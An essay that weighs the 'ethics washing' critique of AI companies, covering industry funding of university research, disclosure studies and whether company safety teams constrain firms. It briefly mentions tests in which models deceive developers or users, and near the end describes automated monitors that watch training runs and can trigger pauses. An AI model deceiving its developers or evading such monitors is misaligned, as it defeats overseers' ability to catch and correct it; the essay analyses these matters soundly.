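Some details don't fit a simple story of industry against ethicists. Bergmann worked for a company. A section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems shrank to a footnote after two academics on the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

He wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI investment on an ethics hub and a network across European universities. He represented 850 universities in the group, so his proposal would have benefited the people he spoke for. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh responded to the Commission's later White Paper on AI in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. The article's introduction raises the question of whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

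In *The Invention of 'Ethical AI'* (*The Intercept*, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" served a lobbying effort to avoid legal restrictions on controversial technologies, and that universities lent it credibility. Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted the article in *Economies of Virtue* (2022).

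The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, worth $27 million and based at the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, paid for many of Ito's projects. Most of the money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. The fund's first director had led public policy on AI at Google. Companies often cited research the fund had supported when they announced their own ethics initiatives.

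Ochigame distinguishes three possibilities for regulating a technology: no law, which leaves ethical principles voluntary; moderate law, which requires technical adjustments that don't seriously reduce profits; and restrictive law, which limits or bans the technology. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose the third. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder legislation, notably in Washington state, that would require measures such as tests for bias. In Ochigame's view, research on "fair" algorithms suited that position because it presented the problem as one that better engineering could solve.

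Ochigame also had access to private discussions. In meetings with executives, Ito complained of "whitewashing" by the Partnership on AI, whose advice to California on scoring defendants before trial contradicted research by Ochigame and his colleagues. One colleague warned in an internal email of "the risk of legitimation". These remarks support premise 2, that ethics work supplies legitimacy, because people doing the work saw it happening.

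Ochigame's evidence for premise 4 is the lobbying over facial recognition. It shows that Microsoft wanted a mild law and that some research fitted its case, but not that Washington state legislators would have passed a ban without that research. The four cities passed their bans when "ethical AI" was most fashionable. Ochigame concedes that some of the research was useful. He also believes that Cynthia Dwork, a founder of algorithmic fairness, had honest intentions, although she told him that Microsoft managers had encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems".

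### Premise 1: companies need legitimacy

People can distrust a company and still buy its products, and investors may not mind the distrust as long as sales continue. If neither group cares about ethics, companies gain little from appearing ethical, and the critics have to explain why companies pay for safety and ethics work.

Green (2021) points to filings in which Alphabet and Microsoft told investors that reputational harm was a business risk. Such filings list almost everything that could go wrong, so they are weak evidence of how much the companies worry about their reputations.

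Better evidence comes from groups other than customers. Google dissolved its AI advisory council in 2019, soon after 2,556 of its workers signed a petition against one member. City councils that ban facial recognition remove a market for it, whatever buyers think of the product. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti attributes these retreats to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, in a longer version of her article on ethics bashing published in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021).

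So AI companies do need acceptance, but from a narrower group than critics usually suggest. They need it from people who can withhold something hard to replace, such as skilled labour, public contracts or permission to operate. They may need very little acceptance from someone who wants help with an email.

### Premise 2: safety and ethics work supplies legitimacy

Much safety and ethics work embarrasses companies. A study that finds a product biased, or a test in which a model deceives its developers, would seem to damage a company's legitimacy. If hostile findings also count as a source of legitimacy, the premise may apply to everything anyone writes about AI.

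Critics have two good answers. The first is that a company can gain credit for open-mindedness by listening politely to criticism, even if it changes nothing. Ochigame watched Ito raise moral concerns with executives in a friendly way while asking them for money, and concluded that "amicable criticism can serve as leverage for entering into business relationships".

Criticism of one fault can make the rest of a product seem acceptable. Suppose researchers show that a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than black people, and the company corrects it. Bietti points out that police could still use the corrected system in ways that harm black people. The research was accurate and the correction was an improvement, but people may conclude from them that accuracy was the only objection to the system.

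Phan and colleagues discuss a third possibility, "criti-hype", a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A critic who exaggerates what a product can do, even to condemn it, may help to sell it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that critics benefit too. A grant of 9,000 Australian dollars funded the start of their own project, and they had noticed that the ethics of AI was "eminently fundable".

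But a scholar can win a post by attacking OpenAI without doing OpenAI any good. The premise that safety and ethics work benefits companies is plausible for work that a company pays for, hosts or can quote in its own favour. It is much less plausible for research by people who have no connection with the companies and want to shrink them. Critics who extend the premise to all safety and ethics work cannot explain why companies welcome some researchers and avoid others.

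### Premise 3: the work constrains companies too little

Defenders of safety and ethics work can fairly ask how much constraint would be enough, because without a standard, a critic can dismiss any safeguard by imagining a stronger one. Financial regulators miss frauds and food inspectors miss contaminated kitchens, yet few people conclude that their work is only for show.

Wagner offers a standard of sorts. He distinguishes "thin" from "thick" approaches to ethics, and sets six minimum conditions for a thick one:

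- The organisation involves everyone with a stake in the matter, early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees the process from outside, though not necessarily in public.
- The organisation makes decisions transparently, so that outsiders can learn the reasons for them.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing these values over others.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights.
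- It explains how its commitments relate to existing law and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner's conditions are useful for finding weak arrangements. Bietti reported in 2021 that Apple had forbidden its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, to make public appearances, and that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. The Microsoft board would fail the condition on transparency. But the conditions mostly concern procedure. A company could consult widely, publish its reasons and still release every product it had planned.

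The philosopher Lisa Herzog and colleagues offer a more demanding definition of ethics washing, in which the conclusions of research "will not significantly affect the adoption of the technology". Mich Ciurria, a philosopher and a severe critic of company ethics, quotes it in Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026). Outsiders can therefore look for a launch that a company cancelled, delayed or altered because of what its ethicists found. Bietti suspects that such cases are rare where the business model is at stake, because in-house ethicists can advise on a product but can hardly propose limits on the business that employs them.

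*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as ethics that serves as a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The contrast is a little too sharp, since a practice can be both. A financial audit, for example, improves a company's reputation with lenders because it restricts what the company can report.

How much constraint a company needs to earn its legitimacy depends on how constrained the public believes it is. If a company says that managers may ignore its advisers' opinions, and people understand this, weak advisers mislead nobody. If it compares its evaluators with bank supervisors, as Amodei did, people may reasonably suppose that somebody can stop the company, and the evaluators would need far more power to justify that trust. Premise 3 is therefore about the difference between how constrained people think a company is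 and how constrained it actually is, so a critic can't establish it just by showing that safety staff sometimes lose arguments.

### Premise 4: the legitimacy weakens pressure for binding rules

Scrutiny could just as well increase the demand for law, because researchers who find faults give legislators reasons and evidence for acting. Even company bodies sometimes support public oversight, as when the ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, recognised its importance for facial recognition. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, five years after the guidelines that disappointed Metzinger.

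Bietti describes how ethics initiatives might have the opposite effect. They can mislead the public into thinking that a contested practice has become acceptable, which creates a "legitimacy buffer" around the company. People then pay less attention, and activist groups with little money are left to watch the company. An initiative can also draw attention to the questions that are safest for the company to discuss. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on controversial posts. Bietti grants that the board may bring useful transparency, but she thinks it also protects Facebook from courts and legislators, and keeps debate on individual posts while the company goes on designing its News Feed algorithms as it pleases.

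Ochigame's distinction between moderate and restrictive law helps reconcile these accounts. Safety and ethics work might increase support for some regulation while reducing support for a ban. For example, a legislator who learns that researchers can test facial recognition for bias has a reason to require the tests and perhaps less reason to forbid the product. Counting laws would then miss the effect, because the critics object partly to which laws are passed.

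Another version of the premise concerns laws already in force. The subtitle of *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Molavi Vasse'i, 2019) calls the European guidelines "a procrastination of effective law enforcement". Wagner makes a similar point with the question about the Charter. This version is easier to assess because one can check whether an authority had the power to act and whether it waited for a voluntary process to finish.

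Bietti and Wagner propose plausible mechanisms, but neither measures how strong they are. Experiments on how voluntary measures affect support for legislation can test part of the premise. Testing the rest requires studying the history of particular bills, in which lobbying, elections and scandals may matter far more than ethics teams.

### Whether any evidence could refute the critique

Defenders of company ethics work complain that critics call a company reckless if it employs no ethicists and accuse it of using them to look respectable if it does.

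Ciurria's essay shows that the complaint has some basis. She calls it ridiculous to assume that technology companies have a legitimate interest in ethics. She writes that companies typically hire ethicists to approve their latest project, and that they dismiss those who point out major risks. She cites Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. On this view, an ethicist who stays is evidence of compliance, one who leaves is evidence that the company doesn't tolerate criticism, and a company that kept its ethicist and changed its product would presumably be doing so to protect its profits.

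Ciurria may be right about Google. But if she would interpret every possible outcome the same way, her general claim doesn't depend on what happened to Gebru, and the case can't support it. She could avoid this problem by using the definition she quotes from Herzog and colleagues, under which a company could pass or fail depending on whether ethicists' conclusions affect which technologies it adopts.

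A critic can consistently blame one company for ignoring ethics and another for practising it. A landlord is at fault for a building with no fire escape and for one whose fire escape leads nowhere, because both lack a way out. A working fire escape would satisfy the critic. Similarly, the critique of companies remains open to evidence as long as a company could do something the critic would accept.

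The critique can be tested without judging companies' motives. Christoph Lütge, who headed an AI ethics centre in Munich that Facebook had funded, replied to Metzinger in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that even if people question a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". Lütge had an obvious interest in that answer, but critics can accept it because each of their premises can be stated as a claim about outcomes.

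| Premise | Evidence that would count against it | Why the evidence is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies need legitimacy | Companies that dismiss their safety staff or break their pledges lose no employees, contracts or political support as a result | Other events affect the same companies at the same time |
| 2. The work supplies it | People who learn about a company's safety team or outside evaluators trust the company no more than people who don't | What people say in a survey may differ from how they act |
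| 3. The work constrains companies too little | Staff or evaluators regularly stop or change profitable products, without outside pressure, as far as the public believes they can | Companies keep most of these decisions private |
| 4. The legitimacy weakens pressure for binding rules | People who know about the work support strict law as strongly as others do, and legislators use its findings to pass rules that companies oppose | Nobody can observe the laws that would have passed without the work |

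Critics have to take particular care with the premise about law, because they can make any outcome fit it. If no law passes, they can say that ethics work prevented it. If a moderate law passes, they can say that the industry wanted it. If a ban passes, they can credit activists who succeeded despite the ethicists. To avoid this, critics need to say in advance which provisions would hurt the companies. Lobbying records can help, because they show what companies asked for before anyone knew the outcome.

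Critics who object to the industry itself have little need for premise 3, because they would oppose the companies even if safety and ethics work constrained them well.

### Misused ethics and shared responsibility

Bietti thinks critics have often attacked the wrong thing. She coined "ethics bashing" for the habit of treating ethics as nothing more than what companies do in its name. One of her examples is the human rights expert Philip Alston's joke at a 2018 AI Now event that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Another is Paul Nemitz's argument that sorts AI problems into those that can be left to ethics and those that need enforceable law.

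In the 2021 version, Bietti answers that law and ethics are not alternatives. People need moral reasons to decide that a technology deserves a ban, and judges rely on moral and political commitments when they interpret a statute. The charge that companies misuse ethics to avoid regulation is also a moral argument. Bietti believes that serious moral thinking about AI leads to effective laws and outside checks, and that philosophers therefore have no reason to defend self-regulation in the name of philosophy.

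Bietti concludes that the companies' ethics efforts "largely remain a façade", for three reasons. The work rarely benefits society, because the company controls its scope. It also loses much of its value as inquiry, because a philosopher who may ask how to correct a product, but not whether anyone should use it, can't follow the argument to its end. And even good work can help protect the company's legitimacy. Bietti accepts that many in-house ethicists mean well, but she objects to the limits on what they can ask, which good intentions don't remove.

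Critics such as Ochigame can accept most of what Bietti says, since his target was "ethical AI" as companies sponsored it. Green also sees the dispute as one over what ethics means and who gets to define it. A critic could still ask Bietti why companies found ethics so easy to misuse. Part of the answer may be that general principles, such as a promise to treat people fairly, don't commit a company to any particular action. Bietti herself says that high-level codes are often too abstract to guide decisions.

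Edward Harcourt's argument about "us-washing" challenges the critics' choice of culprit. Harcourt compares blaming AI to scapegoating, in which a community loads its own faults onto an animal and feels purified. He recalls a notice on a railway station cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people had already turned human warmth into a customer service tool, so a chatbot that asks how its users are feeling should surprise nobody. He also rejects the idea that greedy producers are to blame and consumers are innocent, because consumers enjoy having things, and other people, arranged for their satisfaction.

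Critics of the companies can answer that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A company that designs a chatbot is no less responsible for its flattery because customers enjoy it. Customers also can't see how a company trains its models or decides when to release them. If the public shares responsibility for AI, passing laws is the most effective way to act on it, and the critics have been asking for laws.

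Harcourt's point about consumers raises a difficulty for premise 4, though he doesn't draw it out. If people want the products badly enough, legislators may hesitate to restrict them whether or not the companies employ ethicists. Critics would then be blaming safety and ethics work for protection that comes mainly from the products' popularity.

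## Company money in university research on AI ethics and safety

AI companies and other large technology firms fund a good deal of university research on ethics and safety. Critics say this money buys the companies credibility (premise 2) and that it changes what scholars study or what they find. These claims need separate evidence, because a company could improve its reputation by funding research it never influenced, and it could also steer research that hardly anyone outside the field hears about.

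### Facebook's gift to Munich

In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million to set up a centre for research on AI ethics. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that year that universities give up their role as critics when they take the industry's money to study practices at the core of its business. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen cites the gift as an example of a wider practice in which companies fund universities that employ well-regarded scholars instead of paying the scholars directly, an arrangement the scholars find easier to defend.

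Facebook could benefit from the gift as soon as it was announced, because the company could then point to an ethics centre at a leading technical university. It had spent much of the previous year apologising for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users.

It is much harder to say whether the money affected the research. Benkler wrote in the year of the gift, when the centre had little work to judge. Parviainen, writing five years later, discusses the gift but not what the centre did with it. To support the second complaint, a critic would have to compare what the centre's staff later published about Facebook's business, such as targeted advertising, with the output of a similar centre that had other funders. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, should not object to that test, since he thinks outcomes are what count.

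### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made the best-known attempt to count company ties among AI ethics scholars. They listed the 267 research faculty in four computer science departments, at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used personal websites and published CVs to record whether each person had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They also recorded whether a company had paid for part of the person's doctoral or postdoctoral training or had ever employed them, even as an intern or consultant. When these sources gave too little information, they entered "unknown".

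They counted people as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

| Faculty | Grant or award from a company | Any financial tie, past or present |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 known (52%) | 125 of 148 known (84%) |
| Working on AI (135) | 48 of 83 known (58%) | 75 of 85 known (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper (49) | 19 of 33 known (58%) | 32 of 33 known (97%) |

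The most striking figure, 97%, is also the least informative, because it counts a summer internship taken years ago the same as a current grant and leaves out the 16 people whose ties Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. Of all 49 ethics faculty, 65% had known ties of some kind and 39% had known grants or awards. People who have won company awards probably like to list them, so the known cases may overstate how common such awards are. But Abdalla and Abdalla took every published CV as complete, so they would have missed any grant that a scholar left out.

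Faculty who had written about ethics were no more likely to have a company grant than AI faculty in general. Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider group because companies' interest in all kinds of AI might explain the ethicists' ties to them. Their figures fit that explanation well, since they show that companies put a lot of money into AI departments but don't suggest that companies target ethicists in particular.

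Abdalla and Abdalla also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on the social effects of AI. Of the 17 articles they found, 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies.

They infer from the faculty figures that companies can influence what ethics scholars work on. But they did not compare what funded and unfunded scholars wrote, so they have shown an opportunity for influence but not whether it had any effect. They acknowledge that they cannot prove any intention to influence, and that four elite departments may not represent other universities. The data are also from 2020, before today's AI companies had much money to give away.

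### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

The "grey hoodie" plays on Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. In 1954, with cigarette sales falling after reports that smoking caused lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to work closely with the people who safeguard public health, and they set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 the body claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers.

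Much of this science was sound. But lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of tobacco on health. One favoured topic was whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, lawyers showed the jury a list of the universities and medical schools the funding body had supported.

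Technology companies have behaved like the tobacco industry in some ways. They gave more to research on the harms of their products once public opinion had turned and legislation looked likely, and they have cited that research as a sign of responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections, and Google has advertised the number of papers it has released on responsible AI. The defence that sponsored research is good research fails because the tobacco industry could have said the same.

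The comparison with tobacco companies does not hold for intent, because historians know what those companies wanted from internal documents that lawsuits forced them to release in 1998, and nobody has a comparable archive from the technology companies. The tobacco companies also had one well-established finding to cast doubt on, and AI ethics has no equivalent. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is easier to point to a death than to show that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy. Scholars also often need a company's permission to study its AI system, while doctors could study smokers without a cigarette company's help.

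Abdalla and Abdalla explain that they chose tobacco as the comparison partly because readers already find it distasteful. Colleagues who read early versions were defensive, and became more willing to consider the argument once they had tobacco in mind. That may be good teaching, but it means the comparison persuades partly through readers' dislike of tobacco.

### What the sponsor gains in reputation

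Parviainen took the idea of a "virtue economy" from Phan and colleagues, who set out what each party gets from it. The scholar gets money, which buys time. The university gets income and can claim that its research has impact. The company gets an association with a scholar whose good opinion counts because the scholar isn't its employee. That association would do little for the company if it obviously controlled the scholar.

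Scholars therefore can't answer the complaint about credibility by saying that their sponsor never interfered, because their freedom is part of what the company is paying for. That reply does answer the other complaint, that the money alters research. People on both sides often confuse the two complaints.

An academic's name can be valuable to a project even if she does no work on it. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe a case, based on real events, in which a law lecturer declined to advise a research project on surveillance technology because she thought it violated human rights. The applicants listed her as their ethics adviser anyway and won the grant. She complained to the funding agency but received no reply.

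Conference sponsorship is a more open form of the same exchange. FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, took money from Google in each of its first three years and from Microsoft and Facebook in two of them. By 2023, according to Parviainen, $75,000 bought a sponsor a mention in the opening and closing remarks and a logo at the venue. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that companies take part to certify their commitment to ethics. That may be true, but most people who see the logo are specialists, many of them critics of the sponsors, and a logo seems unlikely to win them over. Companies also go to such conferences to recruit.

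Executives' statements to legislators provide better evidence. Young and colleagues report that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited work by an MIT laboratory and a nonprofit called Cortico as independent evidence in testimony to the House of Representatives, although Twitter had been collaborating closely with both. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Eric Schmidt of Google cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had helped to fund it. Legislators are among the few people whose acceptance companies need, and in both cases an executive used a scholar's independence to persuade them. This supports premise 2 only insofar as it concerns the companies' purposes, because the critics don't measure whether the legislators were persuaded.

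Phan and colleagues go further, arguing that ethics research can move freely between universities and companies only if it has little effect on the business. Once it threatens profits, they argue, researchers lose their appointments and status. They cite Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, but she was an employee, and a company can dismiss an employee more easily than it can take back a grant from a tenured professor.

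### How money could change the research

The simplest way for a company to influence research is to choose which topics to fund. It can find scholars whose interests already suit it and fund them to publish more, which will shift the field without anyone changing their mind or being dishonest. Herzog and colleagues worry, for example, that scholars will study how to use self-driving cars accountably and stop asking whether anyone needs them.

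Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics that company and university researchers choose. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They then used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. Company researchers increasingly focused on work done before a product's release, such as alignment and testing. By the end of the period, only university researchers were paying attention to ethics and bias.

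The gap was much smaller on some subjects that could embarrass companies. About 4% of the companies' papers dealt with matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or copyright, compared with only 6% of the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employer, not by funder, so they can't say whether company grants explain why universities publish so little on these subjects. They suggest another reason, that scholars can't get the data.

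**Dependence on computing and data** affects even scholars who have never taken a company's money. Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the AI advances of the 2010s came less from scientific breakthroughs than from concentrated data and computing power, which a few companies control. This control gives them influence over any university that wants to study AI. She compares their influence to that of the American military during the Cold War, when it shaped academic research and punished dissenters.

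*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 language-processing conference. Of these, 87 relied on at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. Aitken and colleagues stress that their figures don't prove corporate capture. They also cite research in which industry-funded academics published more and said they could pursue more novel questions.

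Lack of data may limit university researchers more than lack of computing power. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies have the logs of how people use their models and the reports of what has gone wrong. When companies do share data with universities, they typically require approval before publication, which gives them direct power over the findings even without a grant.

**Self-censorship** is the hardest effect to document, because it leaves no trace if it works, and it has the least evidence. Young and colleagues quote one respondent to a survey of 60 people involved in FAccT, who said that some questions are "not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Both this comment and the leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" concern researchers inside companies. Their academic co-authors presumably feel some of the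 same pressure.

Abdalla and Abdalla suspect, but cannot show, that company money influences academics who merely receive funding. They note that Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry, has been largely quiet about its funders' ethical failings, but they admit that the funding may not be the reason. Mohamed Abdalla drew part of his own income from the institute when he co-wrote the paper, and he had previously interned at Google. The money didn't silence him, but it may have silenced other scholars, who would then not have written such a paper.

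### The evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades, and people who worry about AI often cite their results. The main source is Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which pooled 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with their own results (0.70 to 0.98). The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference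 there (confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93).

The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the usual checks for bias, and sponsored studies more often had satisfactory "blinding", which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something those checks don't detect. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the possible sources they suggested: how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data, selects results for publication and describes them. Peer review may likewise miss a sponsor's influence on AI research.

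Still, there are good reasons not to apply these numbers to AI ethics. A drug trial compares a product with an alternative, and the result either favours the product or doesn't. A paper on whether the police may justly use software to predict crime has no such result. In safety research, it can be hard even to tell which finding the sponsor would prefer. If a scholar finds that a company's model deceives its users, the company gets bad publicity, but it also learns of a fault it can repair and gains some support for its claim to take risks seriously.

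A drug company pays for a trial of its own product and may run the trial itself, whereas a gift like Facebook's pays for years of work by many people, most of it not about the sponsor's products. Such a gift probably affects individual findings less than a drug company's money affects a trial, but it may have more effect on which subjects researchers choose.

The medical evidence applies most directly when a company pays scholars to test its product. Young and colleagues describe how, in 2021, a team from Northeastern University audited software that Pymetrics sold for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid the team, gave it access to source code that outsiders never see, and set the audit's criteria. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The audit may have been accurate, but it resembles a sponsored drug trial closely enough that a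 reader should read it with the same caution.

### Recent counts of ties and disclosure

The most thorough recent study covers research on social media, which shares many sponsors with AI ethics. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties between their 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted an author as tied to a company if he or she had worked for it, collaborated with its staff or taken its money within the three to five years for which the journal requires disclosure.

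By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie, but only 20% revealed one to readers. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and the published articles disclosed none of those ties. The true figures are probably higher, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

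Company support was also very concentrated. Most authors had no company ties, and a tenth of all authors accounted for 79% of the years of support. Those with the most papers in these journals nearly always had ties. Articles with ties drew about twice as much attention in other research, policy documents and the news as articles without them.

Articles with industry ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. One would expect this if companies preferred scholars to study their users instead of their products. Research on mental health showed no such imbalance, though companies might seem to have at least as much to fear from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked only at the articles' subjects, not their findings, and they can't say whether companies changed what scholars studied or picked scholars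 who were already studying those subjects.

Estimates of company involvement in AI research depend heavily on whether one counts funding or authors' employers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, read the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies had funded 10% of papers, and public bodies or nonprofits had funded 51%. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company. That share rose to more than a third in 2024. Neither study separates out ethics or safety papers.

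Nobody seems to have compared the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored papers on the same questions in AI ethics or safety, as the Cochrane reviewers did for drugs. Until someone does, the claim that company money changes findings in this field rests on analogy. There is some direct evidence that it affects which subjects get studied, mostly from neighbouring fields.

### Three replies from scholars who take the money

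**Sponsored scholars have published work that damages their sponsors.** Phan and colleagues, who are critics of the industry, say that its support has "unquestionably" made a great deal of good, independent scholarship possible. One of their examples of early research on bias is a 2013 article by Kate Crawford, who was then working for Microsoft. Such cases show that company money doesn't always buy silence, but it could still bias a field overall. That bias is well established in medicine, even though companies have paid for many trials that went against them.

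**Public money is scarce.** In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-military academic research into AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Phan and colleagues report that about five in six applicants for Australia's most prestigious early-career grant are unsuccessful. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that the main obstacles to running studies with human participants were a lack of time, funding and access to participants.

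But Gnewuch and Ruas found five times as many papers with public or nonprofit funding as with company funding, so scholars do have other sources. The argument that they need company money is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A philosopher mainly needs time, which a modest public grant can pay for. Someone who studies the safety of large models has a much better case for accepting company support, because they need computing power and access that no ordinary grant will cover. In either case, the scarcity of other funding explains why scholars take company money but doesn't change how that money affects their work.

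Disclosure might be enough if scholars disclosed their ties to companies. In the social media study, most of the articles with ties failed to mention them, though they appeared in journals that require disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main association for language-processing research, whose conferences publish many of the field's most important papers, did not require authors to state their conflicts of interest. They suggest adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form. This would take almost no effort, and it would let researchers compare sponsored and unsponsored findings, a comparison that is missing so far. The Cochrane reviewers could make such a comparison in their own work only because they could tell who had paid for each study.

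A declaration of interests helps readers judge the paper it appears in. It can't help with subjects that a field has neglected, because papers that were never written have no declarations. It also misses arrangements made above the level of the individual researcher. Herzog and colleagues point out that a company can endow a professorship because it expects trouble over a product, and the person appointed may never know this. They therefore want universities to examine sponsorship across a whole field, and academics to agree on what they will refuse.

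Abdalla and Abdalla would go further. They think that anyone who claims to study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies, but that computer scientists could still take company money to work on technical problems. This rule would be workable for much of AI ethics but hard to apply to AI safety, where the technical problem is often to find out what harm the sponsor's product might do.

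## Whether company safety teams and pledges constrain the companies

A company's safety staff depend on it more than scholars depend on a sponsor, because the company pays their salaries, decides what they may see and can close their team. Premise 3, that safety and ethics work constrains companies too little to justify the credibility it brings them, should therefore be easiest to confirm in their case. But these staff also work closer to the company's decisions than outsiders do, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models on safety grounds.

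### What gives an office power

The scholars who judged Google's 2019 advisory council merely symbolic took their test from an older theory of organisations. In 1971 David Hickson and four colleagues set out to explain why some departments get their way more often than others. They argued that departments depend on one another, and that a department has power when the others can't get on without something it controls. This requires three things:

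- The department copes effectively with an uncertainty that the organisation faces.
- The organisation can't easily replace it.
- Its work is central, which means that it connects with the work of many other departments and that the organisation would soon be in trouble if it stopped.

A department needs all of these to have any power in this sense, and the more it has of each, the more power it has.

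Google wanted its council to consider hard cases such as facial recognition, which the company was clearly uncertain how to handle. A body can help an organisation cope with uncertainty only if it affects what the organisation does next, and the council's advice was not binding. Google could also replace the council easily, and said on dissolving it that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. The members were volunteers who were to meet four times a year, so they could not have been central to the daily work of building products. The council fails the test because of its design, but its performance can't be judged because it was dissolved before it gave any advice.

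OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a harder case. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the group consists of leaders from different parts of the company and recommends what safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that fell short of stricter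 security requirements, and slowed the model's development.

Safety work at OpenAI also became more central that month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that now watch all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These teams can halt a training run within the hour, a kind of power that Google's council never had.

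It is less clear whether OpenAI could easily replace the group. Its members are company leaders, and the company could presumably appoint others. The researchers under them have rarer skills, but OpenAI dismissed three of those researchers that autumn.

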